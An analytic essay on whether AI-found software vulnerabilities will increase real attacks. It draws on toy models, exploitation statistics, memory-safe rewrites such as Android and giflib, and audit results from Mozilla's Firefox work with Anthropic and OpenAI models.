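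Garfinkel and Dafoe treated better automated tools as equivalent to more investment by both sides. They thought the short-term effect on security was ambiguous. More searching might help attackers at first, but if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws, the overlap would help defenders. In the long run they expected defenders to benefit if the tools could find a large majority of the flaws, faster than new ones appeared.

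The model counts a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it, but attackers can exploit the flaw until a patch is installed. Finding the same flaws as the attacker therefore helps much less with a slowly patched industrial controller than with a browser that updates itself.

### A toy model of a shrinking pool

Garfinkel and Dafoe's basic model also assumes that no new flaws appear. The following toy model, with invented numbers, includes new flaws. A program starts with 1,000 flaws. Before each audit, developers add 50 more through new features and faulty fixes. Each audit then finds 80% of the flaws present, and the developers fix every flaw found.

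The first audit starts with 1,050 flaws and leaves 210. The second starts with 260 and leaves 52, which is close to the 95% reduction that Aas suggested. The third leaves about 20. After that, the number falls only slightly and settles at 12.5, averaged over many such programs, because the 50 new flaws then bring the total to 62.5 and the audit removes 50.

More generally, if developers add n flaws between audits and each audit removes a fraction f, the number left after an audit settles at

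n × (1 − f) / f

The original 1,000 flaws do not appear in this formula, so a program that began with 10,000 would reach the same remainder after a few more audits. In the long run, security depends on how many flaws developers add and how thorough the audits are. If developers add 200 flaws each time instead of 50, the remainder rises to 50. If they keep adding 50 but each audit removes 95%, it falls below three.

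This is the simplest form of the optimists' case. The number of flaws can't reach zero while the code keeps changing, but it can fall to a small, stable level, and attackers would have to work much harder to find those that remained. However, the model assumes that every flaw is equally likely to be found in each audit.

### Flaws beyond a model's reach

Suppose instead that the 1,000 flaws range evenly in difficulty from 0 to 100, and that a model can detect only those below its limit. For simplicity, assume that developers add no new flaws. The first model has a limit of 60, so it can detect 600 flaws, and each audit again removes 80% of the remaining flaws that its model can detect. The fifth audit uses a new model with a limit of 80.

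| Audit | Model's limit | Flaws found | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 480 | 520 |
| 2 | 60 | 96 | 424 |
| 3 | 60 | 19 | 405 |
| 4 | 60 | 4 | 401 |
| 5 | 80 | 161 | 240 |

After four audits, 401 of the original 1,000 flaws remain. Another audit with the same model would find about one of them, so the program looks almost clean, but the new model finds 161 on its first attempt. The earlier results were a good guide to what the old model would find next, but they gave no information about what the new one would find. If developers also added 50 flaws before each audit, about 20 of them would lie above the first model's limit, and these hidden flaws would accumulate even as the audits kept finding few problems.

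Comparing two audits does not solve this. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, suggested borrowing a method biologists use to count frogs in a pond. They catch and mark some frogs, release them, and later count how many frogs in a second catch have marks. If they catch 41 frogs the first time and 62 the second, and six of the 62 have marks, the pond holds about 41 × 62 / 6 = 424 frogs, or 377 with a correction for small samples. For a program, two independent audits replace the two catches, and the flaws found by both correspond to the marked frogs in the second catch.

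The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. In the toy program, two independent audits of the original code by models with a limit of 60 would each find 480 flaws and would have about 384 in common. The estimate would be 480 × 480 / 384, or 600. That is the correct count of the flaws those models can find, but it omits the other 400. Geer knew that some flaws are harder to find than others, and cited advice to group them by difficulty and estimate each group separately. But this works only if at least two searchers find some of the same flaws in each group, so it can't count a group of flaws that nobody can find yet.

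An early count of a program's flaws can be far too low, as an audit of the Linux kernel shows. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), a column published by the security company ESET, reports that Yan Shoshitaishvili and students at Arizona State University first found about 300 flaws in the kernel using older GPT models. After they improved their methods, the total rose to about 600 and then to about 1,000. The column's author, Tony Anscombe, still hopes that discoveries will peak and then decline. He suggests that once models have worked through the existing software, only improvements to the models would lead to new finds in it.

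A clean audit is still useful in the second toy model. The 401 remaining flaws do no harm while every attacker's model also has a limit of 60 or less. They become dangerous when an attacker gets a stronger model before the defender has used an equally strong one and installed the fixes. Schneier expects models to remove the obvious flaws first and leave subtle ones, which would become more valuable to attackers because they were rare.

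The disagreement with Mozilla is about how many flaws are too hard for current models to find. If Holley is right that an elite researcher could find any of Firefox's flaws, and that models have already reached that level, there should be few. A stronger model auditing a well-cleared version of Firefox would then find little except flaws that developers had added since the last audit. A sudden jump in the number of old flaws found, like the one in the fifth row of the table, would be evidence against his view.

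## The case for removing whole classes of flaw

A team that fixes a program one flaw at a time can plan better if it knows roughly how many flaws remain. In his July 2026 essay *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Alex Gaynor says this is one of the hardest things for a security engineer to work out. A team knows which reported flaws it has yet to patch. It can estimate the rest from how long past flaws went unnoticed, but only by assuming that people will keep finding flaws at the old rate. Gaynor remembers this assumption failing once before, when fuzzers became good enough to find flaws in almost any program that reads a complicated file format. It has now failed again because of AI models. Gaynor works for Anthropic, but he recommends much more than buying audits.

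### Fixing the cause

Gaynor wants teams to look for flaws that share a cause and then remove the cause. Years ago he helped a team with a few hundred thousand lines of old web code. Every database query in it was open to SQL injection, a flaw in which text from a visitor can become part of a command to the database. Together with a similar flaw in how the site built its pages, this accounted for at least 90% of the vulnerabilities. The team wrote a single function that keeps visitors' text separate from the command, and moved every query to it rather than reviewing the queries one by one. It also added an automatic check that rejects new code that queries the database any other way. Within a week or two this had fixed thousands of flaws without anyone needing to count them first, and the check kept them from coming back.

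Gaynor argues that a team swamped with reports will stay swamped unless it takes on such a project, even if it feels it has no time for one. He accepts that individual fixes will arrive slightly later in the meantime, but he doesn't estimate how much longer the software would be exposed as a result.

Some well-staffed teams can keep up without removing whole classes of flaw. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and few open-source projects have that many to call on.

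Gaynor concedes that some flaws have no common cause to remove. But he judges that developers could remove six of the ten leading causes, including the top three, of the flaws that attackers were known to have exploited in 2025.

Jack Cable, who helped build the "secure by design" programme at the US agency CISA, made a similar case to a House subcommittee in June 2026. He now runs Corridor, which sells security tools for AI coding. According to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, Cable said that only 6% of the 1,500 vulnerabilities Anthropic had disclosed from its Mythos audits had a fix. In a talk a few weeks later, *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?* (Cable, 2026), he added that nearly all the flaws the models find belong to classes that developers have understood for decades. If a language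 or design rules out a class, even a stronger model can't find flaws of that kind. Defenders who take this route don't need a model as good as the attacker's, but they remain exposed to classes that nobody has recognised yet, as Spectre once was.

Melissa Hathaway, a former White House adviser on cybersecurity, agrees about the cause. In the abstract of her article, which Schneier (2026) posted in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, she blames decades of accumulated flaws on an industry that put quick release ahead of secure design. But her most urgent recommendations are for repair, through coordinated large-scale patching and steady investment in automated fixes. Better design does not help an installed product until somebody replaces or updates it, so her emphasis suits old systems and Gaynor's suits software still under development.

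### Four remedies and their limits

Programs in C and C++ manage their own memory. A mistake can make them read or write outside the space set aside for some data, or use space they have already given up. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Go prevent most of these errors, because the compiler rejects the faulty code or the running program stops the operation. Cable cites estimates that these languages could prevent about 60 to 70% of the vulnerabilities in products written in unsafe languages. They don't prevent logic errors, such as a missing check on who may open a file.

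Rust also lets programmers mark code as "unsafe", which they need for work such as controlling hardware or calling C code, but the compiler can't guarantee memory safety there. Rust's standard library has unsafe code underneath its safe functions, and Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, reports that an AI scanner at Microsoft found several memory-safety flaws in it. Some could affect programs written entirely in safe Rust. Bae still thinks Rust's high standard is worth keeping. One fix to the library can protect every program that uses it, once developers rebuild those programs, whereas C programmers can make the same mistake separately in each program.

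A second remedy is isolation, which limits what an attacker gains from any one of the flaws that remain. Firefox's sandbox is one example, but a sandbox is also software and can have flaws of its own. Mozilla reports that Mythos Preview found several ways out of the sandbox, as well as a gap in RLBox, a separate tool that confines libraries written by other people.

The same audit offers some evidence that a design change can withstand a stronger auditor. In earlier years, researchers had reported several sandbox escapes that relied on altering prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects take their behaviour. Instead of fixing each escape separately, Mozilla froze the prototypes in the privileged part of the browser by default, so that code could no longer alter them. According to the logs of the 2026 audit, the model tried this kind of attack many times and failed, though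 it found hundreds of flaws elsewhere in the browser. Mozilla is judging its own work here, and one model's failure doesn't prove that no route exists.

Formal verification goes further, at least in principle. It uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009 its developers proved that about 8,700 lines of C behaved as their specification required, which ruled out memory errors and many other errors in that code. The proof took roughly 20 person-years and assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written low-level code worked correctly.

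A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and only if those assumptions hold. If a payroll program's specification omits who may see salaries, a program that shows them to everyone can still pass. In 2017 Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems that had machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or caused wrong results. The bugs arose where the systems broke assumptions behind the proofs, mostly at the boundary between verified and unverified code.

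The simplest remedy is to delete code, which removes every flaw in it, including kinds nobody has thought of, and leaves nothing to audit. One of the flaws Mozilla fixed had been in Firefox for 20 years, in its support for XSLT, an old language for transforming documents. The same feature had several other serious flaws. Google announced in 2025 that it planned to remove XSLT from Chrome for security reasons. Deletion hurts people who still depend on the feature, and it doesn't reach copies of the software that never update. Aas mentions a few rare projects in which language models find few flaws, and credits their choice of technology, testing and verification, and careful limits on what the software does.

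### Memory safety in Android

Google began moving new Android development to memory-safe languages around 2019 and left most of the old code in place. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. It says the number of these flaws also fell, to a projected 36 in 2024, so the lower share isn't just the result of other flaws becoming more common. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, November 2025) reports that the share had dropped below 20% for the first time.

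Android then contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, against about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. A rate based on one flaw is uncertain, but assuming such flaws turn up at random, finding only one would be unlikely if the expected number were above about 5.6. Even 5.6 would be only 1.1 per million lines, roughly 900 times fewer than in C and C++. A bigger problem with the comparison is that people have had many more years to search the older C and C++ code.

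The figures are also relevant to worries about unsafe Rust. About 4% of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines, is in unsafe sections. If those sections had flaws at the same rate as C and C++ code, they alone would contain around 200.

Google has promoted Rust for years, and it was also making its C and C++ code safer over the same period, so the new languages may not account for all of the improvement. The results also predate the AI audits of 2026. Android's November 2026 update fixed 216 vulnerabilities, compared with 25 in October, as the Japanese software site 窓の杜 reported in *2026年11月のAndroidセキュリティ情報、216件の脆弱性* (2026). Those totals cover flaws of every kind, so they do not show whether the share of memory-safety flaws has changed.

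### Whether old code is safe to leave

Google's decision to leave old code alone rests on a finding about age. Suppose a vulnerability lasts λ years on average before somebody finds it, and is equally likely to come to light in any year. The share of the original flaws still present after t years is then

e<sup>−t/λ</sup>

Google's simulation uses a λ of 2.5 years, at which 13.5% of the flaws remain after five years. New code would therefore have about 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. The ratio is 3.4 with flaw lifetimes from a 2022 study of open-source software by Alexopoulos and colleagues. With either ratio, a team gains less from rewriting code as the code gets older. Google concluded that the problem was "overwhelmingly with new code".

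The weakness is in λ, the average lifetime of a flaw, which researchers can calculate only from flaws that somebody has found. The average leaves out any flaw that auditors have so far been unable to find, however old it is. With λ at 2.5 years, only about three flaws in 10,000 should survive for 20 years. Yet models have found flaws that had lasted 27 years in OpenBSD, 16 in FFmpeg, and 15 and 20 in Firefox.

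A few old flaws don't overturn the finding, because large programs have had thousands of flaws and a few would survive by chance. The published examples also don't show how common old flaws are, since Mozilla released 12 reports to illustrate its work and calls the selection somewhat arbitrary. The examples do fit the earlier toy model in which some flaws stay hidden until a better auditor arrives. If many flaws are hidden this way, safer languages are still the right choice for new code, but the case for leaving old code untouched is weaker than Google thought in 2024. Sorting a large, complete set of AI-found flaws by the age of the code would help show how common such hidden flaws are.

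### Translating old code with AI

The other argument against rewriting was its cost, which has fallen quickly. *Translating C to Rust* (Larson, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o1, the best model on a benchmark of 100 C projects, solved 15% of the tasks, or 37% when it could repair its mistakes. o1 is now several generations old. *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) used repeated repair to raise the success rate on 2,653 C programs from 54% to 80%, again with an older model. It also found that some classes of vulnerability in the C programs persisted in the Rust versions. In *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025), developers needed four and a half hours on average to finish translations that had failed some of their tests.

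Google has since put a translated library into production. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* that engineers used Google's Gemini model to rewrite giflib, a library for reading GIF images, in Rust. The library has only about 3,000 lines of C. People had to correct the model's handling of memory ownership, especially where the Rust code exchanged data with C code. The engineers decoded more than 30 million real images with both versions and compared the results bit by bit. They also ran a fuzzer for six days.

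This testing uncovered a memory-safety flaw that an earlier patch had introduced into the original C library. An outside researcher later reported the same flaw, but by then Google's production systems were running the Rust version and were not affected. Performance stayed about the same. Google also removed the sandbox it had used for decoding images, which reduced delays but took away a second layer of protection. The flaws in Rust's standard library are a reason for other teams to be cautious about doing the same.

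Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, is a larger case. In 2026 its developers used AI to rewrite it in Rust from Zig, which lacks Rust's guarantees. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, as saying that a large percentage of the bugs on one list were memory errors that safe Rust would reject or handle automatically. Vaughan (2026) warns that such a rewrite must pass the old program's tests, but that passing them is not enough. Tests cover the behaviour that developers thought to check, and security flaws are often in behaviour they overlooked.

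For that reason, checking may now take more work than translating. The think tank IFP has proposed moving 100 million lines of critical code to Rust, more than 30,000 times as much code as giflib, and considers human review the main bottleneck. DARPA's TRACTOR programme funds research on automatic translation from C to Rust. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes Intel's work on testing at scale whether the old and new programs are equivalent. Cable told the subcommittee that security rewrites which once took years and millions of dollars now take weeks and thousands of dollars. The giflib project makes this believable for a small library with a well-defined job and millions of sample files, but it is weaker evidence for a program whose correct behaviour nobody has written down.

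### Proofs with AI help

AI models could reduce the labour that has kept formal verification rare. They are suited to writing proofs because a program called a proof checker can test every step and reject any proof that contains a mistake, so nobody has to trust the model. People still have to decide whether the specification describes what they want.

Trying to prove a program correct can also reveal flaws in it. In work published in December 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to prove that safe Rust code is type-safe, a property on which its memory safety depends. Claude returned dozens of counterexamples, according to *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026). One came from a flaw that had been in the compiler for more than seven years and let safe code read memory it had already released. The project also found over 100 flaws in the part of the Linux kernel that checks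 certain small programs before the kernel runs them.

The proofs in this work were informal arguments written by the model, and no proof checker verified them. The results therefore show what models can do as auditors, but not the cost of a fully checked proof for a large product. They also show the limits of a guarantee, because a proof about a Rust program's source code normally assumes that the compiler is correct, and here the compiler was wrong.

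### New flaws from rewriting and from AI-written code

Any rewrite can introduce flaws that the old code did not have. Android's experience suggests that the choice of language affects this risk. Vander Stoep reports that developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as comparable C++ changes, and that Rust changes spent 25% less time in review. These figures come mainly from experienced engineers writing new code, so machine translations of old code may not do as well.

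The greater worry is the amount of new code. According to Cable's testimony, GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, reported 14 times more code committed in 2026 than in 2025. He believes AI agents write more secure code per line than people do, but that the growth in volume outweighs the improvement. Corridor reports vulnerabilities in 13% of the code changes agents make, and says that giving agents the right security information at the planning stage reduces vulnerabilities by 60%. Corridor sells this kind of help, so both figures support its business.

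The earlier toy model of a shrinking pool, in which each audit removes 80% of the flaws present, shows how much volume matters. The table starts from that model's result and applies Cable's figures in turn.

| Change, added to those above it | New flaws between audits | Flaws left after each audit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 12.5 |
| 14 times as much new code, with the same flaws per line | 700 | 175 |
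| Security guidance that prevents 60% of flaws | 280 | 70 |
| A memory-safe language that prevents 70% of the rest | 84 | 21 |

Better audits alone would have to remove about 98% of the flaws present each time to bring 175 back to 12.5. Prevention almost offsets the growth in code, even with audits no better than before. The last row is optimistic, because the two kinds of prevention may stop some of the same flaws and because much new software already uses memory-safe languages such as Python and JavaScript. The second row may be too pessimistic for any particular product, because growth across all of GitHub includes a lot of code that nobody will ever deploy.

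Independent tests also find many flaws in AI-written code. Cable puts the rate at roughly 20 to 40% for even the best models on BaxBench, a benchmark of server programs. That figure depends on the security instructions the models receive and on whether the count includes only programs that otherwise work, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary AI-written code is vulnerable. Models learn partly from insecure human code, and better training data might correct that problem. Cable thinks flaws that depend on context are a harder problem. A model may write a permission check that looks sensible but lets the wrong employees see a customer's records, because nobody told it the company's rules. Rust's compiler would accept that code, and so would a proof checker if the specification left out the same rules.

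## The case that more discovery need not mean more attacks

Removing a flaw makes people safer only if attackers would have used it, and records of past attacks suggest that attackers use very few flaws. Some security experts conclude that a large increase in discovered flaws need not bring a proportional increase in attacks.

### A backlog that already existed

Niels Provos, a former head of security at the payments company Stripe, wrote the OpenBSD code that contained the 27-year-old flaw Mythos Preview found. He said in an August 2026 interview, summarised by the newsletter Resilient Cyber, that talk of a "Vulnpocalypse" was overstated because companies already had more known flaws than they could manage.

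Figures from before the AI audits support him. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research on hundreds of companies in which the median company fixed 15.5% of its open flaws each month. An attacker can already choose from many flaws at such a company, so a few more make little difference. The argument is weaker for owners who patch promptly, because they have few known flaws and a new one may give attackers a way in that they did not have before.

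Provos also argues that finding flaws doesn't require a frontier model. In *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, he reports finding the OpenBSD flaw again with Anthropic's ordinary commercial models. Each investigation with those models cost about $30 to $150. The OpenBSD test was easier than the original discovery, because Provos knew about the flaw and sometimes steered the model. The result with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, is stronger evidence, because the model found a previously unreported, 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library.

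If finding flaws was already this cheap and attacks did not surge, a shortage of flaws probably did not hold attackers back. But Provos's tests, which aimed to prove that flaws were real, did not produce finished exploits. Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview's clear advance was in building exploits, so his results provide little evidence about the skill that may have been scarce.

Provos (2026), in *The day after the zero-days*, would rather limit what an attacker can do after using a flaw. For example, many attackers need a company's servers to contact unapproved internet addresses, and the company can block those connections. Stripe had this control when the Log4j flaw became public, and Provos took the three-day weekend off. He estimates that three such controls would have hindered about 65% of the breaches he analysed.

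Controls like these have existed for more than a decade, yet most companies lack them. Provos blames incentives that lead companies to do just enough to avoid looking negligent. He favours rules that hold them accountable, such as the EU's NIS2 directive. He still warns that a defence built on patching "collapses" when flaws become easy to find.

### Known flaws and attacked flaws

CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026), a newsletter from Cisco's threat research unit Talos, compares it with the list of all published flaws, known as CVEs. The number of CVEs grew by 105% in a year, while the number of known exploited flaws grew by 37%, after a 30% rise the year before. Rosendahl writes that the exploited flaws "didn't explode" but leaves open whether they will.

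The gap between disclosed and exploited flaws is wider in Microsoft's monthly updates, which averaged about 100 advisories before June 2026 and reached 975 in September. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), another Talos post, reports that attackers had used three of the September flaws. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the October update had 1,415 advisories and one known exploited flaw. But Talos published the October figure on the day of the update, before attackers had time to use the newly disclosed flaws. Talos is part of Cisco, which sells products that protect systems until owners can patch them, so it has little commercial reason to play down the danger.

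The security company VulnCheck keeps a broader list of exploited flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that additions to the list rose by 10% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while new CVEs rose by 45%. Attackers used about 200 of the new flaws within 31 days of publication, much the same as in 2024 and 2025.

Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found a sharper rise. It confirmed attacks on 146 newly disclosed high-severity flaws in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. The surge in AI-found flaws came later, so it can't explain this rise, but the rise does show that attackers can double their use of serious new flaws within a year.

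### What share of flaws attackers use

Jacobs and colleagues found attempts to exploit 12,243 of the 192,035 CVEs published by the end of 2022, or 6.4%. Their data covers attacks from July 2016 to December 2022. The share successfully exploited could be higher, because most of the sensors recognise known attack patterns and so miss attacks that nobody has yet described. It could also be lower, because the sensors record failed attempts, including those against patched systems.

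The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit also depends on how long they have had to do it. In *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a paper from NIST and CISA, Mell and Spring (2025) estimated the share that someone had observed being exploited by January 2025.

| CVEs published since | Estimated share exploited |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | 1.5% |
| February 2022 | 4.7% |
| April 2021 | 8.7% |
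| All dates | 14.6% |

Older flaws have had more time to attract attacks, but the estimates for them are less reliable. Mell and Spring counted observed exploitation because "we cannot measure what we cannot see". CISA's catalogue gives a much lower share of exploited flaws, under 0.75% at the end of 2025, partly because it covers only flaws relevant to the US government or critical infrastructure.

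The share of CVEs that attackers use can fall without making anyone safer. If the number of CVEs doubles and attackers use as many as before, the share halves. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026), in *Vulnerability Abundance*, expect the share to keep falling for this reason. The sceptics' better evidence is that the number of flaws attacked soon after publication has stayed flat.

### Why attackers leave most flaws unused

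An exploit takes skilled work to build before it earns anything, but little effort to reuse. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) applies this to criminals who attack in bulk. If a criminal can already break into a million machines that run the same version of a program, an exploit for a second flaw in that version would add nothing, because it would reach the same machines.

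The second exploit becomes worth building as owners patch the first flaw. If N machines are open at the start and patches arrive at a steady rate λ, the number still open after time t is

N × e<sup>−λt</sup>

If patches take six months to reach 90% of the million machines, about 316,000 are still vulnerable after three months and 100,000 after six. The criminal can keep using the old exploit until it earns too little to justify putting off a new one. The model therefore predicts that mass attackers will usually use one flaw per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. Two million attack signatures recorded by the security company Symantec supported these predictions.

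Even among the flaws that attackers use, a few also receive most of the attacks. In *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation?*, Allodi (2015) studied 75.7 million attacks on 374 flaws and found that less than 10% of the flaws accounted for more than 90% of the attacks. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos explain that a few exploits can threaten most machines. If four systems run on 90% of the world's machines, one working exploit for each system puts all of those machines at risk.

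An exploit also has to work reliably on other people's machines. In a RAND study, developing a working exploit took a median of 22 days. Attackers often cannot rely on published exploit code instead. VulnCheck (2026) counted more than 14,400 exploits for flaws with 2025 identifiers, but AI had written many of them, and some did not work.

Stealing a password or deceiving an employee may be cheaper than exploiting a software flaw. In July 2020, attackers deceived Twitter employees to gain access to an internal tool, then took over more than 130 prominent accounts. But software flaws remain a major way in. Cisco Talos found that attackers had exploited internet-facing applications in nearly 40% of the incidents it handled in the last quarter of 2025, with phishing second. A few flaws can account for a large share of break-ins. Exploited applications had figured in over 60% of incidents a quarter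 earlier, when attacks using ToolShell, a set of flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint, surged.

The model of Allodi and colleagues does not cover spies and other targeted attackers, who may spend heavily on a zero-day to reach one valuable victim. These results are therefore less reassuring for the operator of a power grid than for the owner of an ordinary office network.

### Two of Anthropic's 442 flaws

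The most direct test so far is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published on 9 November, which counted 442 CVEs whose discovery was credited to Anthropic. Attackers were known to have used two of them, or 0.45%. VulnCheck compiled the list from CVE records, security advisories, changes to the Linux kernel and Anthropic's records, then compared it with its own list of exploited flaws. VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers use, so it benefits if customers believe that most flaws can wait.

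In July, Garrity reported that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4% for all flaws. Anthropic's flaws look unusually harmless against the 1.4% rate, perhaps partly because it was calculated by dividing all flaws first exploited in the half-year, including old ones, by the number of new CVEs.

A fairer comparison uses only new flaws. Garrity's figures imply about 35,000 new CVEs in the first half of 2026, of which attackers used about 200, or 0.6%, within 31 days. At that rate, attackers would use two or three of Anthropic's 442 flaws. They have used two, which is roughly in line with other recent flaws, though many of Anthropic's have been public for longer than 31 days. With only two cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 1.6%.

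The way these flaws became public is a bigger problem for the sceptics. Anthropic uses coordinated disclosure, and if that works, attackers should use few of the flaws, however dangerous they would otherwise have been. The count is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if attackers searched the same code first. It also leaves out most of Anthropic's findings, which have no public CVE.

Some attacks on the 442 may also not have happened yet, or not have been discovered. Fewer than half of the 884 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list in 2025 had 2025 identifiers. AI's role in attacks is even harder to observe. Townsend (2026), in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*, reports that Rapid7 found AI in just 8% of the incidents it tracked. This figure may be too low, because investigators can seldom tell from the traces of a break-in how the attacker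 found the flaw or built the exploit.

### If exploits become cheap

Attackers have been selective partly because exploits were expensive. Vauda, in *Failure got cheap*, summarises a simple model from a 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues. An exploit is worth building if

profit per victim × number of victims > cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

Suppose each victim yields $10. An exploit that costs $20,000 needs more than 2,000 victims to pay off, but one that costs $200 needs just over 20. Cheaper exploits therefore make it worthwhile to attack programs with few users, which attackers used to ignore.

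Even if exploits took less work to write, attackers would not use every flaw, because a second flaw in the same version of a program reaches no new machines while the first one works. The model of Allodi and colleagues suggests that attackers would instead attack more programs, replace exploits sooner after a patch, and exploit flaws that used to be too difficult. A product that was safe because few people used it would lose much of that protection.

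In March 2026 the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted by Willison, predicted that coding agents would drastically change the economics of exploit development within months. A week later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, with restricted access. If open-weight models follow about eight months behind, as Lbath and colleagues estimate, attackers would get similar abilities around December 2026. The attack records up to November therefore come mostly from a period when few attackers could use AI to build exploits so cheaply.

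### Evidence that would count against each side

The second half of 2026 offers a rough test of the sceptics' view. If CVEs keep appearing at the pace of July to early November, there will be about 80,000. Attackers would use about 450 of them within 31 days if early exploitation rose in proportion to the number of CVEs, or about 200 if it stayed flat. A result near 450 would be strong evidence against the sceptics, but one near 200 would support them only modestly, because attackers are probably only now getting models comparable to Mythos Preview.

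A harder test for those who expect more attacks will come in 2027. If open-weight models have matched Mythos Preview at building exploits for a year and attackers still use no more flaws than before, cost was probably not the main limit on attacks. The comparison should allow the same time for attacks on each year's flaws to appear, and should count breaches as well as flaws. As Hinton notes, CISA's catalogue counts distinct flaws, so it would not show an increase in attacks that reused the same few exploits.

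Neither test fully covers attacks on latent flaws. A sustained rise in zero-day attacks, especially on programs with few users, would count against the sceptics even if most published flaws remained unused. There is little sign of such a rise so far. Rosendahl found that 29% of the 2026 flaws in CISA's catalogue were added on the day they became public, compared with 27% in 2025.

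## Do stronger models find what earlier audits missed?

Attackers can use a latent flaw only if defenders' audits have left it in place. Holley expects later audits of a well-searched program to find little except recently added flaws. The case for planning ahead depends on each stronger model finding old flaws that the last one missed. Firefox, curl and Linux have now gone through several rounds of AI auditing, but the rounds can be compared only roughly because the model, tools, effort and code usually all changed between them.

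### What researchers knew before AI audits

People have been slow to find the flaws in a program. Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated in 2022 that flaws in large open-source projects lasted about four years on average. They lasted about two years in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, and about seven in the encryption library OpenSSL. Ozment and Schechter found that reports of old flaws in the OpenBSD operating system fell by half, but that took years of searching by a project known for its care.

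Two searchers also seldom found the same flaw. RAND estimated from a private collection of about 200 exploits that outsiders rediscover 5.7% of zero-days a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied more than 4,300 reported flaws and put the rate at 15 to 20% a year. People who collect exploits have reason to keep the ones that others are unlikely to find, which may explain much of the difference. Even the higher rate means that either many flaws remained or people were looking in different places.

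### Firefox

Before 2026, Mozilla had tried language models, including GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, on high-risk Firefox code, but they raised too many false alarms to be practical. Early in 2026, Anthropic searched the browser with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that in two weeks the team covered nearly 6,000 C++ files and sent Mozilla 112 reports. These included 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. A Mozilla engineer said in Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) that Mozilla's team had to mobilise as if for a security incident to handle the reports.

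An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then led to the 271 fixes in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of those flaws high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that normal use, such as opening a web page, can trigger the flaw, whether or not anyone has built an exploit.

Mozilla credits both better models and better tools for the rise from 14 high-severity flaws to 180. After the first audit, it built its own harness, the software that sets a model to work, runs its tests and discards claims it can't reproduce. Engineers ran many copies in parallel and used their knowledge of Firefox to choose where to look. Even with Opus 4.6, the new harness found what Mozilla calls an "impressive amount" of previously unknown vulnerabilities. Mozilla gives no number for these, but Firefox's monthly security fixes rose from 20 or 30 in 2025 to 60 or 70 in February and March 2026, before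 the big release.

Its figures for April allow a closer look:

| How Mozilla learned of the flaw | Security fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other models in the same harness | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mythos Preview therefore accounted for about 308 of the 423 fixes, roughly eight times as many as all the other models in the same harness combined. This is good evidence that the model mattered, but how much is unclear because Mozilla does not say how long each model ran or which code each one searched. The older models also searched first, so some of the flaws they could find were already fixed.

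A later model has searched the same browser. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra for security work, to a small group of approved customers. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reports that the model helped find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that Mozilla rated all of them high severity, and that OpenAI also showed 30 known issues were worse than people had thought. The figures are OpenAI's own and help it sell the model, but Mozilla's ratings and fixes give them some outside support.

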